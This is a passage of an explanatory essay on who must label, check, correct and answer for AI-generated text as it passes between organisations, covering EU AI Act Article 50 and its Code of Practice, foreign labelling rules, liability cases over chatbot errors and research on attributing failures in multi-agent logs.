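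During the drafting, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) wanted the Code to require signatories to retain existing records of which systems had handled the content and add their own mark to the chain. The final Code contains a weaker requirement to retain records. Signatories must mark their own output but don't have to connect that mark to earlier ones, and the Code only encourages them to record details such as the system's name and the time of generation.

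Signatories' terms of use must also forbid customers from intentionally removing metadata marks. Developers of open-source systems need only mention this as good practice. Signatories may not sell or advertise tools meant to circumvent the marks, but this rule doesn't bind non-signatories, such as the developer of the GitHub tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark.

Signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, which should help people who have a text but don't know which company's model wrote it. They can use a shared query method, a joint detector, or a public signpost in the text that points to the right detector. For free-form text, they may still restrict the detectors to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

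### What an agent should tell its user

The European Commission's guidance on agents comes closest to a duty to warn people about inherited AI text. Under Article 50(1), providers must design agents so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The Commission adds that an agent should tell the person instructing it that it is an AI at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting. These steps include occasions when the agent "receives, processes, or relies upon outputs generated by other AI systems".

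Read literally, this means the agent should remind its user at that moment that it is an AI. The sentence doesn't clearly require the agent to identify the other system or say which figure came from it. Such a reminder would not tell the resident that the 15 came from a machine summary.

A provider could go further and have its assistant flag AI sources, but the assistant would first have to recognise them. It could read a visible label on the news site's article. Without a label, it would need access to the right company's detector and a passage long enough to test. Article 50(1) does not cover background calls between AI systems when the output is not meant to reach a person.

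### What counts as human review

The water briefing informs the public about public health, so the agency must label it unless the editorial exception applies. The exception requires that a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

In the European Commission's reading, review means that people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Editorial control means that somebody such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses that power, including by checking facts and verifying that sources are trustworthy. A spelling check doesn't count, and neither does an automated review, a quick approval or the mere existence of an editorial policy. In one of the Commission's examples of a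 failed review, an AI system reviews and edits articles written by another AI system before a person checks the grammar.

The agency had editorial responsibility for the briefing, but the official never opened the laboratory report, so there was no review and the agency should have labelled the briefing. The Commission lists AI-generated public safety warnings that an official approves before release as an example of exempt text, but to fit its own definition, the approval would have to include a check of the facts.

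The exception for reviewed text no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after a person has signed off. Suppose the official compares every figure with the laboratory reports and corrects the 15 to 1.5, and a tool then condenses the briefing for the agency's home page. The condensed version needs a label or a new review. A spelling correction after the sign-off would probably require neither.

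The Code requires organisations that rely on the exception, other than media companies with their own editorial standards, to have a written policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for review. They must also publish contact details. But Bontcheva and colleagues say organisations need not document individual reviews. A resident who asks whether anyone compared this week's briefing with report 212 might therefore get the policy and contact details but no record of a check.

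The Code also defines the text that needs a label more narrowly than the AI Act does. Read literally, it covers only text that has had no human review or editorial control and for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. Under the Act, either condition is enough to require a label, so the unread briefing needs one even though the agency signed it. Since the Code does not replace the Act, the agency would be unwise to rely on the narrower wording.

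The exception leaves later readers with less information about origin. If a web page has no label, a person may have written it, a person may have reviewed an AI draft, or the publisher may have broken the rule. A sufficiently long text should still contain the provider's watermark after review, because the provider's duty to mark doesn't depend on what the deployer does later. According to the Code, the label is meant to inform people about artificial origin, not trustworthiness.

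### Reposting, summarising and translating

What the news site has to do depends on how it uses the agency's briefing:

| The news site... | Mark from the AI provider | Label from the news site |
|---|---|---|
| reposts the briefing word for word | No new mark | No |
| has a model summarise it | Yes, if the summary is long enough or in a file | Yes, unless a person reviews the summary |
| has a model translate it | Not required | Probably, unless a person reviews the translation |
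| has a journalist rewrite it without AI | No new mark | No |

The entry for translation is uncertain because the European Commission lists a reviewed AI translation among its examples of the editorial exception. This suggests that some AI translations would need a label without the exception, even though translations need no mark under Article 50(2).

A site that only reposts the briefing is not a deployer, because it did not use an AI system to produce the text. The Commission strongly encourages such sites, and online platforms, to preserve marks and labels. If a site deletes the label, it doesn't breach Article 50, although media law or the EU's rules for online platforms may apply. The resident who had a model write the neighbourhood post probably has no labelling duty either, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. That would change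 if the website brought in regular income.

The agency's own duty extends a little beyond first publication, because it owes the information to everyone who encounters the text for the first time. The Commission also expects deployers with complex distribution chains to take proportionate steps, such as contract terms with their partners, so that the label reaches their foreseeable audience. If the agency sends its briefings to the same news sites every week, it should probably ask them to keep the label. It does not appear to have a duty to pursue copies made by strangers.

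### Who has signed, and who enforces the rules

As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, so 56 had signed both. Large AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI signed only the providers' part. The deployers included several Greek and Lithuanian news sites, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. The list did not include Grok's developer, xAI, or the Chinese model developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

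Companies that don't sign the Code have the same legal duties, but they have to show another way that they comply. The European Commission expects them to compare their own measures with the Code's and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Authorities can count a signatory's compliance with the Code in its favour when they set a fine.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, so the resident could report the agency's unlabelled briefing. Providers that fail to mark their output risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The same maximum applies to deployers. For small and medium-sized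 companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

The marking duty has applied to older systems only since 2 December 2026, so authorities have had almost no time to enforce it against many products already in use.

### China, California and South Korea

China's labelling rules cover more of what happens to a text after it is generated. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, issued by the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies, took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers of chatbots and writing tools must add a visible label to the text or display one beside it, and must put a record in the metadata of generated files. Files that users download, copy or export must also contain the visible label. A provider may supply output without the visible label if a user asks for it, but must explain the user's own labelling duties and keep a log for at least six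 months.

Chinese platforms that distribute content must also check it for marks. A platform labels content as AI-generated if the metadata shows that it is, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform finds only traces. It then adds its own details to the metadata, which starts a chain of provenance records that the EU does not require. Users who post AI content must declare it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, or supply tools for doing so. This ban applies to everyone, whereas the EU's Code binds only those who sign it. But if a site's model drops a label while summarising a page, the removal is probably not malicious, so the ban would not apply. The Chinese measures have no exception for text that a person has reviewed.

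California's AI Transparency Act, like Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026, but its marking rules cover only images, video and audio, so the water briefing would need no mark under it. The law applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to keep the system's ability to add hidden marks, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed it. From January 2027, large online platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data that meets established standards from content.

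South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI products to indicate that the output, including text, comes from AI. The duty does not apply to people or organisations that only use those products. A Korean water agency that published a chatbot's briefing would therefore have no labelling duty under this act, and neither would a news site that copied it.

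## Who answers for an error that passed through several systems?

An authority can fine the water agency for a missing label, but the fine doesn't help a resident who spent money because of the wrong lead figure. To get compensation, the resident has to show which of the five parties is responsible.

An error that passes through several systems raises the problem of many hands, in which several people contribute to an outcome and it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996 and again in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), written with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues. Her 1996 paper listed three other barriers to accountability. Developers excuse errors as unavoidable "bugs", people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software companies use licence terms to keep ownership of their products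 while refusing liability for them.

Nissenbaum borrowed the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of blame, under which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and their action was faulty. In the water case, different parties may meet these two conditions. The summariser company's tool wrote the 15, but if the tool misreads one figure in 100,000 and the company tests it carefully, the company may have done nothing wrong. The official was careless, but the wrong figure existed before the official saw it.

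Cooper and colleagues combine this view with that of the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain itself to a forum that can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. The summariser company has such a relationship with its customer, the agency, and the agency has one with the public. This arrangement does not oblige the summariser company to explain anything to the resident.

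*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) extends the analysis to AI services that several companies build and run together, and calls the limit of what each company can see its "accountability horizon". The news site can see the agency but not the summariser, and the summariser company never learns that a search assistant repeated its figure. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adds that researchers have documented little about which organisations supply which others, so an outsider may not even be able to list the parties.

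Companies rarely pass warnings down the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: companies treat their knowledge of risks as confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, and some risks arise only when one company's component interacts with another's. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. By that test, the summariser company contributed most to the error, but the agency had the best chance of stopping it because it had both the briefing and the laboratory report.

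### Can anyone find the faulty step?

Dividing responsibility this way requires knowing what happened at each step. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called failure attribution, in which a person or model reads the log of a failed run and identifies which agent and step caused the failure.

The best-known test is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected 184 failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. Three experts marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

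The researchers asked GPT-4o to do the same job. It named the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time, when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. That average combines about 20% on the short logs of the assembled systems, where random guessing would be right 19% of the time, with about 8% on Magentic-One's longer logs, where guessing would be right 4% of the time.

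The methods were better at finding patterns across many failures, and all three correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that caused the most. This helps a developer decide which agent to fix, but a person harmed by a single failure needs to know which agent caused that failure.

Accuracy has risen a lot since then, mainly because newer methods trace which step used which earlier result. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. In its example, one agent retrieves a table of films, a second overlooks *Demon Slayer* when it compares two rankings, and a later step reports that the rankings share five films instead of six. The method links the three steps, finds that the table did contain the film, and identifies the comparison as the faulty step. When the researchers gave the same model, GLM-5.2, the whole log and asked for the faulty step, it was right 17.9% of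 the time, so most of the gain came from the tracing.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. The method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first picks out the 20% of steps that look least like a normal run, then shows a model only those steps and their neighbours.

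| Method | Who&When failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, best results | All 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | 58 from Magentic-One | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | 126 from assembled systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | All 184 | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Even the best of these methods picks the wrong step nearly half the time. Much higher accuracy figures come from tests with planted errors. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on word patterns. It found the faulty step in 90.9% of runs with planted errors, but in 27.1% of runs with naturally occurring errors.

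Planting an error can leave traces that reveal it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined runs in which researchers had inserted a bad instruction into one step and then let the agent continue. In one system, the later steps contained no written reasoning, so the last step with reasoning was faulty in 310 of 311 runs. Small models trained on these runs scored nearly 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points.

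The first mistake is also hard to find in long runs by a single agent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in runs of programming and computer-use agents. The best of six leading models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found it in 26.8% of the programming runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. A much smaller model trained on the researchers' labels did better, so current models may improve quickly with the right training.

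The water case is much easier than these tests. It involves five short texts, and anyone who compared them with the laboratory report would find the faulty hand-off in minutes. But nobody has all five, because they belong to different organisations.

### Which mistake counts as the cause?

Finding every mistake would not settle which one to blame. Under the Who&When definition, the summariser caused the briefing to fail, because its figure of 15 is the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure.

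*Seeing the Whole Elephant* by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) uses a different rule. If a later checker fails to catch an error it was supposed to catch, the rule attributes the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. Under this rule, the official caused the failure if checking figures was part of the official's job.

Each rule suits a different purpose. A developer who wants fewer wrong figures should start with the summariser, while an agency checking whether its review procedure works should start with the official. A court can hold both responsible, although it may have to decide how much each should pay.

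### What a log must contain

Chen, Wang and colleagues also measured how much a log's contents matter. They recorded 220 failures together with everything the agents had received, and not just what they had written. In the water case, the same fields would hold the following:

| Field | Example from the water case |
|---|---|
| Task and instructions | "Shorten each laboratory report for the agency" |
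| System design and settings | The model version, its prompts and tools, and who is supposed to check what |
| Step and agent | Which call wrote the summary, and its place in the sequence |
| Input | The text of report 212, including the 1.5 |
| Output | The summary, including the 15 |
| Tool records | Which file the tool opened, and whether it opened correctly |

An agent that searched complete logs found the step responsible for the error in 30% of cases. This fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without the inputs or the description of the system. Identifying the responsible agent depended less on a full log, with accuracy falling from 66% to 54%. The input matters because a log of outputs would show that the summariser wrote 15 but not that the report said 1.5.

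When the researchers could also re-run the system from a chosen step, accuracy rose to 33%. Re-running helps a developer test a suspicion but can't replace a record of what happened. The summariser's model picks its words partly at random, so a second run might print 1.5, and the company could then argue that its tool works.

Cobbe and colleagues have also proposed a standard they call reviewability, which *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) summarises. It requires organisations to record suitable information about the whole process, including the parts people carry out. For the agency, this would mean recording whether the official opened report 212 before signing, which may decide the case and would not appear in a log of model calls.

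Several companies can each keep perfect logs and still be unable to trace an error, unless the text carries a reference that connects their records. The briefing tool, for example, would have to receive the summariser's log number along with the 15. When agents are involved, a log may also not show which one acted. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys, and only 21.9% give each agent its own identity. They found no standard in use for verifying who authorised whom when one agent delegates work to another, which then delegates it again.

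### Three errors that reached the public

In November 2025 Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without the Israeli club's supporters. According to the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog for England and Wales, the decision to ban them relied on a briefing by West Midlands Police. The Jewish Chronicle reported in *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated for 'gross misconduct'* (2026) that the briefing referred to a match that never took place, allegedly because of an AI hallucination. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, told MPs in January 2026 that the reference to the match had come from Microsoft's Copilot.

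The error passed through several people. The IOPC examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and announced in August 2026 that it was investigating five of those people. A staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. A senior officer who led the drafting allegedly failed to ensure its accuracy, and Guildford may have failed to make sure it was properly scrutinised. The IOPC stressed that disciplinary proceedings may not follow. Besides including the invented match, the briefing allegedly lacked balance about the fans.

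Guildford had stepped down in January. The Coventry Observer reported that he received a £57,800 departure payment in *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*. The supporters, who had no part in the briefing, missed the match.

In the second case, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations agreed to pay the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review, which it published in 2025. Neither the firm nor the department noticed that the review cited works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors, partly because the review credited a colleague with a book she had not written. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. The firm whose name was on the review paid part of the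 cost because its client had a contract to rely on.

KPMG has had the same problem as Deloitte. TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, June 2026) reported that a KPMG publication about AI was full of hallucinations.

In the third case, the error passed through two law firms. A lawyer in the California case *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) used several AI tools to write an outline for a brief. He sent it to lawyers at another firm, who turned it into the brief without knowing or asking whether AI had been involved. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. When the special master, a retired judge handling the dispute, asked about those two, the lawyers removed them and filed a corrected brief that still contained other errors. He rejected the briefs, refused the order the lawyers had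 asked for and made the two firms pay about $31,000.

The *Lacey* brief closely resembles the water briefing because the second firm received a plausible text from a trusted source and built on it. The special master still held both firms responsible, which was easy because both represented the same client before the same court.

### Duties that come with a signature

Lawyers can't excuse an invented citation by saying someone else supplied it. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court paper certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. English courts apply a similar duty. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), a client did the legal research himself using AI tools, and his solicitor put the results into court documents without verifying them. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The High Court found it extraordinary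 that the solicitor had relied on his client for legal research, and referred him to the profession's regulator.

These rules assign responsibility clearly because it depends only on who signed, so the court doesn't have to trace the error through the tools. But the signer owes the duty mainly to the court, and a breach leads to a fine or a disciplinary case, so an outsider who relied on the document gains little directly. The water agency official has duties to an employer, which may discipline the official for signing unread briefings. Whether the resident can also benefit from those duties depends on the law of negligence.

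### A company's own chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024, is the usual starting point on responsibility for chatbot errors. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's rules, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

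Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

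Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, but *Moffatt* shows that ordinary law can still apply to them. However, the decision comes from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts, and it concerned an airline describing its own rules to its own customer. Air Canada knew the right answer, while the operator of a search assistant that repeats a newspaper's figure does not, and the assistant's user may have paid nothing.

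### False statements about a person or business

People can sue for defamation if an AI answer harms them by describing them falsely. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. The journalist soon established that this was false and never published it. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings, and that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any loss.

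Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google the same year with stronger evidence of loss. It alleges that Google's AI summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. The summaries cited real pages, but the company says those pages did not support the statement. Unlike the journalist in *Walters*, the readers were ordinary customers with little reason to doubt a search result.

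A court can also order a company to stop repeating a false statement without awarding damages. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary order against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely stated on X that the campaign group Campact received public money. Under German law, such an order does not require proof that the company was careless, so it suits false answers that nobody intended. The order can stop one company's system from repeating the statement, but it does not remove copies elsewhere online.

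### Defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Makers of defective components can be liable too, and if several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the injured person by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage, for example by failing to check.

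The rules on evidence matter most for errors that pass through several systems. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include logs. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that kept no useful records could therefore be worse off than one that kept them.

However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or damage to a reputation. It also excludes information itself. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the older directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered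 a painful skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product.

It is unclear which of these two rules covers a wrong number from an AI tool. The 15 could be treated as false information, like the hours in the newspaper, or as the result of software that failed to copy a figure correctly. The second description seems more convincing for a tool sold specifically to copy figures accurately than for a general chatbot. Courts have not yet applied the new directive to this question, and the answer will determine how much the directive matters for AI text.

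Each country's law still governs claims based on carelessness. The European Commission proposed common rules to make such claims easier to prove when AI was involved, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Who would answer for the lead figure?

Suppose the resident spends €400 on a water filter after reading that lead stands at 15. The loss is purely financial, so the directive doesn't help. Now suppose the laboratory had measured 15, the summariser had written 1.5, and a child had become ill from drinking the water. The copying error would be the same size, but the directive could apply because the child was injured.

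The agency is the resident's best target in either version. It published the briefing under its own name, and its official didn't open the correct report, which the agency had. In many countries an employer is liable to outsiders for its employees' mistakes at work, so the official would probably face discipline rather than a lawsuit from the resident. But it is uncertain whether a public body owes each reader a duty of care when it publishes free information. *Moffatt* offers only limited support for such a duty, because Moffatt was a paying customer. Courts are generally more willing to find one when someone is injured than when someone only loses money, for example on a filter they didn't need.

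The summariser company answers first to the agency under their contract. The agency could ask for a refund, as the Australian department did, although software contracts often cap liability and require the customer to check the output. The resident has no contract with the company, and many legal systems restrict claims for financial loss between strangers. If a child had become ill, the family could try to claim under the directive. They would have to show that the tool was defective, that it went on the market late enough for the new rules to apply, and that a wrong summary counts as a defect rather than just wrong information. The official's failure to check the summary would not release the company from liability.

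The briefing company has the strongest defence of the five, because its tool copied the 15 faithfully and drew the correct conclusion from it. Anyone blaming the company would have to argue that a safe tool should have received the laboratory report as well as the summary. That argument would be stronger if the company had advertised that the tool checked facts. If the agency had chosen to supply only the summaries, the agency would be mostly responsible.

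The news site repeated an official statement, and press law in some countries lets journalists rely on official sources more readily than on other sources. *Krone-Verlag* suggests that the site's article is not a defective product. The site's disclaimer about automatic summaries might lower what readers can expect, but it is uncertain how far a publisher can disclaim responsibility for text it chose to publish. If the site's own model had added the wrong figure, the site could not blame the agency.

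The search company can argue that its assistant accurately reported what a news site wrote, citing an official source. *Moffatt* makes it hard to argue that the assistant is responsible for itself, but the company may still have taken reasonable care. If someone were injured, terms telling users to verify everything would probably not protect the company, because the directive doesn't let manufacturers exclude liability by contract. It is uncertain whether a free answer that matches its source can be a defect.

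The town's water supplier could also have a claim if it is a private company that lost business. It would have to show that readers understood the false figure as a statement about it and, in many countries, that somebody was at fault. Like Campact, it might more easily get a court order stopping a particular company from repeating the figure. It would have to seek separate orders against the agency, the news site, the search company and the resident whose neighbourhood website carried the post.

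## Should duties attached to the first text follow its copies?

Under EU law, the water agency must label its unread briefing, but a website that copies it word for word does not have to label the copy. The alternative is to attach the duties to the text itself, so that they apply to everyone who passes it on.

That idea covers four duties, and a good rule for one may be a bad rule for another. Suppose all four followed the agency's briefing to the news site, which has a model summarise it:

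| Duty | What the news site would owe |
|---|---|
| Disclose | A statement that a model wrote the agency's briefing, even if a journalist rewrites it by hand |
| Check | A comparison of the 15 with the laboratory report before publication |
| Correct | A new version when the agency changes the 15 to 1.5, and a warning to anyone who took the figure from the article |
| Compensate | Some or all of the €400 that the resident spent on a filter |

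Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, ask whether an AI system's output should come under rules when the system creates it, or when someone stores it, relies on it, exchanges it or acts on it. They find that existing law gives different answers. Creation is enough for copyright and defamation, a stored output can serve as evidence even if nobody relied on it, and the action matters most for accountability. They leave the question open, but their examples are a good reason not to look for one rule that covers all four duties.

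### Rules under which a duty travels

Defamation law has the oldest rule of this kind. At common law, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if they had made it. *The Law and Economics of Online Republication* (Perry, 2021) gives the example of a news agency that sends a defamatory article to newspapers. Every paper that prints it is liable. Naming the source is no defence. Even casting doubt on the statement may not help, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog on American law. A Rhode Island court held in 1985 that a newspaper's report of a rumour about arson could be defamatory, although the paper had written that some residents stretched the facts.

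Strictly speaking, the first speaker keeps the original duty, and whoever repeats the statement takes on a new one. The first speaker's liability can also grow as the statement spreads. In *Pritchard v. Van Nes*, a Canadian court held a person who had posted defamatory remarks on Facebook liable for their further spread there and by email, because anyone who posts on social media must expect others to share the post.

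Under Article 19 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that corrects or erases someone's personal data must inform each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The person can also ask who the recipients are. A weaker rule applies if the organisation has made the data public. The organisation must then take reasonable steps to inform others who process the data, but only when the person has a right to erasure.

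Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, when someone disputes an entry in their credit file, the credit bureau must investigate, usually within 30 days, and must delete an entry that it can't verify. The lender that supplied the entry must also investigate, and if it finds an error, it must report the result to the other nationwide bureaus it gave the entry to. The person who disputed the entry can have the bureau notify employers that received the report in the past two years and anyone else who received it in the past six months. The bureau may restore a deleted entry only if the lender certifies that it is complete and accurate.

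EU food law requires less of each business. Under the principle of "one step back, one step forward", a food business must be able to name the businesses that supplied it and the businesses it supplied. Nobody needs to know the whole chain, because investigators can go from one company's records to the next. Shops don't have to record their customers, but if unsafe food may have reached consumers, the business has to inform them publicly.

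Under a share-alike licence, the duties follow the work. Wikipedia's text, for example, is under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone adapt it if they credit the source, indicate changes and publish the adaptation under the same terms, which then apply to anyone who adapts that version.

### Rules under which it stops or changes hands

American courts have limited the rule on repeating defamation with the wire-service defence, which dates from a 1933 Florida decision. As Perry describes it, a newspaper is not liable for reprinting a story from a recognised and reliable news agency if the paper did not know the story was false, nothing in the story made it look inaccurate, and the paper did not substantially change it. Courts reasoned that a small local paper can't verify every item it receives and would print less news if it had to.

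The rules vary more online. US law gives almost complete immunity to people who repost someone else's content. In Israel, people can be liable for sharing a defamatory post but not for "liking" it, because a user who likes a post neither intends nor controls any further spread. Canada's Supreme Court held that linking to defamatory material does not publish it unless the person linking also repeats the content. Under the Canadian test, a search assistant would have published the contents of the news site's article if it wrote "lead stands at 15 micrograms", but not if it only linked to the article.

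A person can also take over a duty. The EU's label becomes unnecessary once somebody has reviewed the text and holds editorial responsibility for it, so a duty to answer for the content replaces the duty to disclose. Professional rules are similar. *Professional negligence*, a guide by the British law firm Hill Dickinson, cites three publications from the first half of 2026, for lawyers, people preparing court documents and surveyors, and concludes that the professional who used an AI tool is responsible for its errors. Journal editors in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) agreed that authors must not shift responsibility to a tool.

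### Does AI text have what these rules depend on?

| Rule | Who can be found | What has to stay recognisable | Who keeps track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a defamation | Anyone who repeats it publicly | A false statement about a particular person | The injured person |
| GDPR corrections | Recipients of the data | One person's data | The organisation that disclosed it |
| Credit disputes | Bureaus, lenders and recent recipients | One entry in one file | Bureaus and lenders |
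| Food traceability | Direct suppliers and business customers | A batch | Each business, one step each way |
| Share-alike | Whoever publishes an adaptation | The author's wording | The notice on the work |
| Wire-service defence | The news agency | A story printed without substantial change | The newspaper |

AI text has most of these features while it stays among companies that have contracts with each other. The summariser company knows the agency is its customer, the summary is a numbered file, and software can log each hand-off for almost nothing. A rule like the one for food would fit well in that setting.

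Text on the open web quickly becomes hard to trace. The agency doesn't know who has read its briefing, and the content can change as it spreads, with "15 micrograms" becoming "above the legal limit" and then "unsafe". Food also changes along the way, but a baker knows which flour went into the bread. A resident who posts a chatbot's answer may not know that a laboratory summary went into it.

Share-alike licences fit worst. Copyright protects wording, not facts, so anyone could restate the 15 in a new sentence without being bound by the licence. Much AI text may not qualify for copyright at all, because the US Copyright Office requires sufficient human authorship and has argued that prompts alone may not supply it.

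### The duty to disclose

The best argument for a disclosure duty that follows a text's copies is that rewriting would otherwise hide the text's AI origin. If a journalist rewrites the briefing by hand, the article is human writing and needs no AI label, yet its main figure comes from a machine summary that nobody checked. Her readers would have less reason to be suspicious than readers of the briefing, though both would see the same wrong figure.

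The usual objection, that the writer has produced a new text, is a sound reason not to label her article as written by AI, because she chose every word. But the figure is not hers, and a note beside it reading "from the agency's briefing of 4 May" would be true and would let a reader trace the number. The source of a claim should therefore be passed on even where the AI label should not.

Inherited labels would also become so common that they would be uninformative. Suppose a share p of existing texts has an AI label, and a new text draws on k existing texts chosen at random, inheriting the label if any of them has one. The chance that the new text gets a label is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table uses p = 24%, the estimated share of crawlable web pages with AI text in August 2026.

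| Sources per text | New texts that inherit a label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 50 | Over 99.99% |

If the next round of texts also drew on three sources each, 92% of them would have the label. Real writers don't choose sources at random, but a rule that labels any text with even one AI source would still soon label most writing that draws on the web.

One reply is to replace the single label with a description of what the AI did. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, proposes separate scales that authors could apply to a whole document or a single paragraph. The core scales describe how far AI changed the form of an existing text (from F0, no change, to F4, restructuring), how the text came about (from G0, human writing, to G5, an automated or multi-step process) and how it was evaluated (from E0, no review,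 to E4, independent validation). Three optional scales describe why the author used AI, who controlled the process and whether anyone could reconstruct it. Xexéo rates that paper F4, G4, E3, for restructuring, an iterative conversation with a model and full human review.

The water briefing shows a weakness in the evaluation scale. E3 requires that a human reviewed the entire text. The official read the whole briefing, so the agency could claim E3 even though nobody opened the laboratory report. To help later users, the scale would have to record what the reviewer compared the text with. Xexéo also warns that more scales mean more work and false precision, and that a traceable process can still produce a poor text.

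Bandara and colleagues go further and propose a new format for web pages that AI agents read. Each page would declare who wrote it, who commissioned it, which sources it derives from and how much human supervision it received:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI wrote the text and nobody reviewed it |
| 1 | AI wrote it and a person reviewed and edited it |
| 2 | A person wrote it with help from AI |
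| 3 | A person wrote it without AI |

The publisher would sign these declarations together with a hash of the page, and each listed source would have its own signed certificate. An agent could then follow the chain backwards and would give the content less weight if it found only AI-written pages. Bandara and colleagues admit that a publisher can lie about its level, but they argue that the signature shows who lied and that revoking the publisher's key would remove trust from all its pages.

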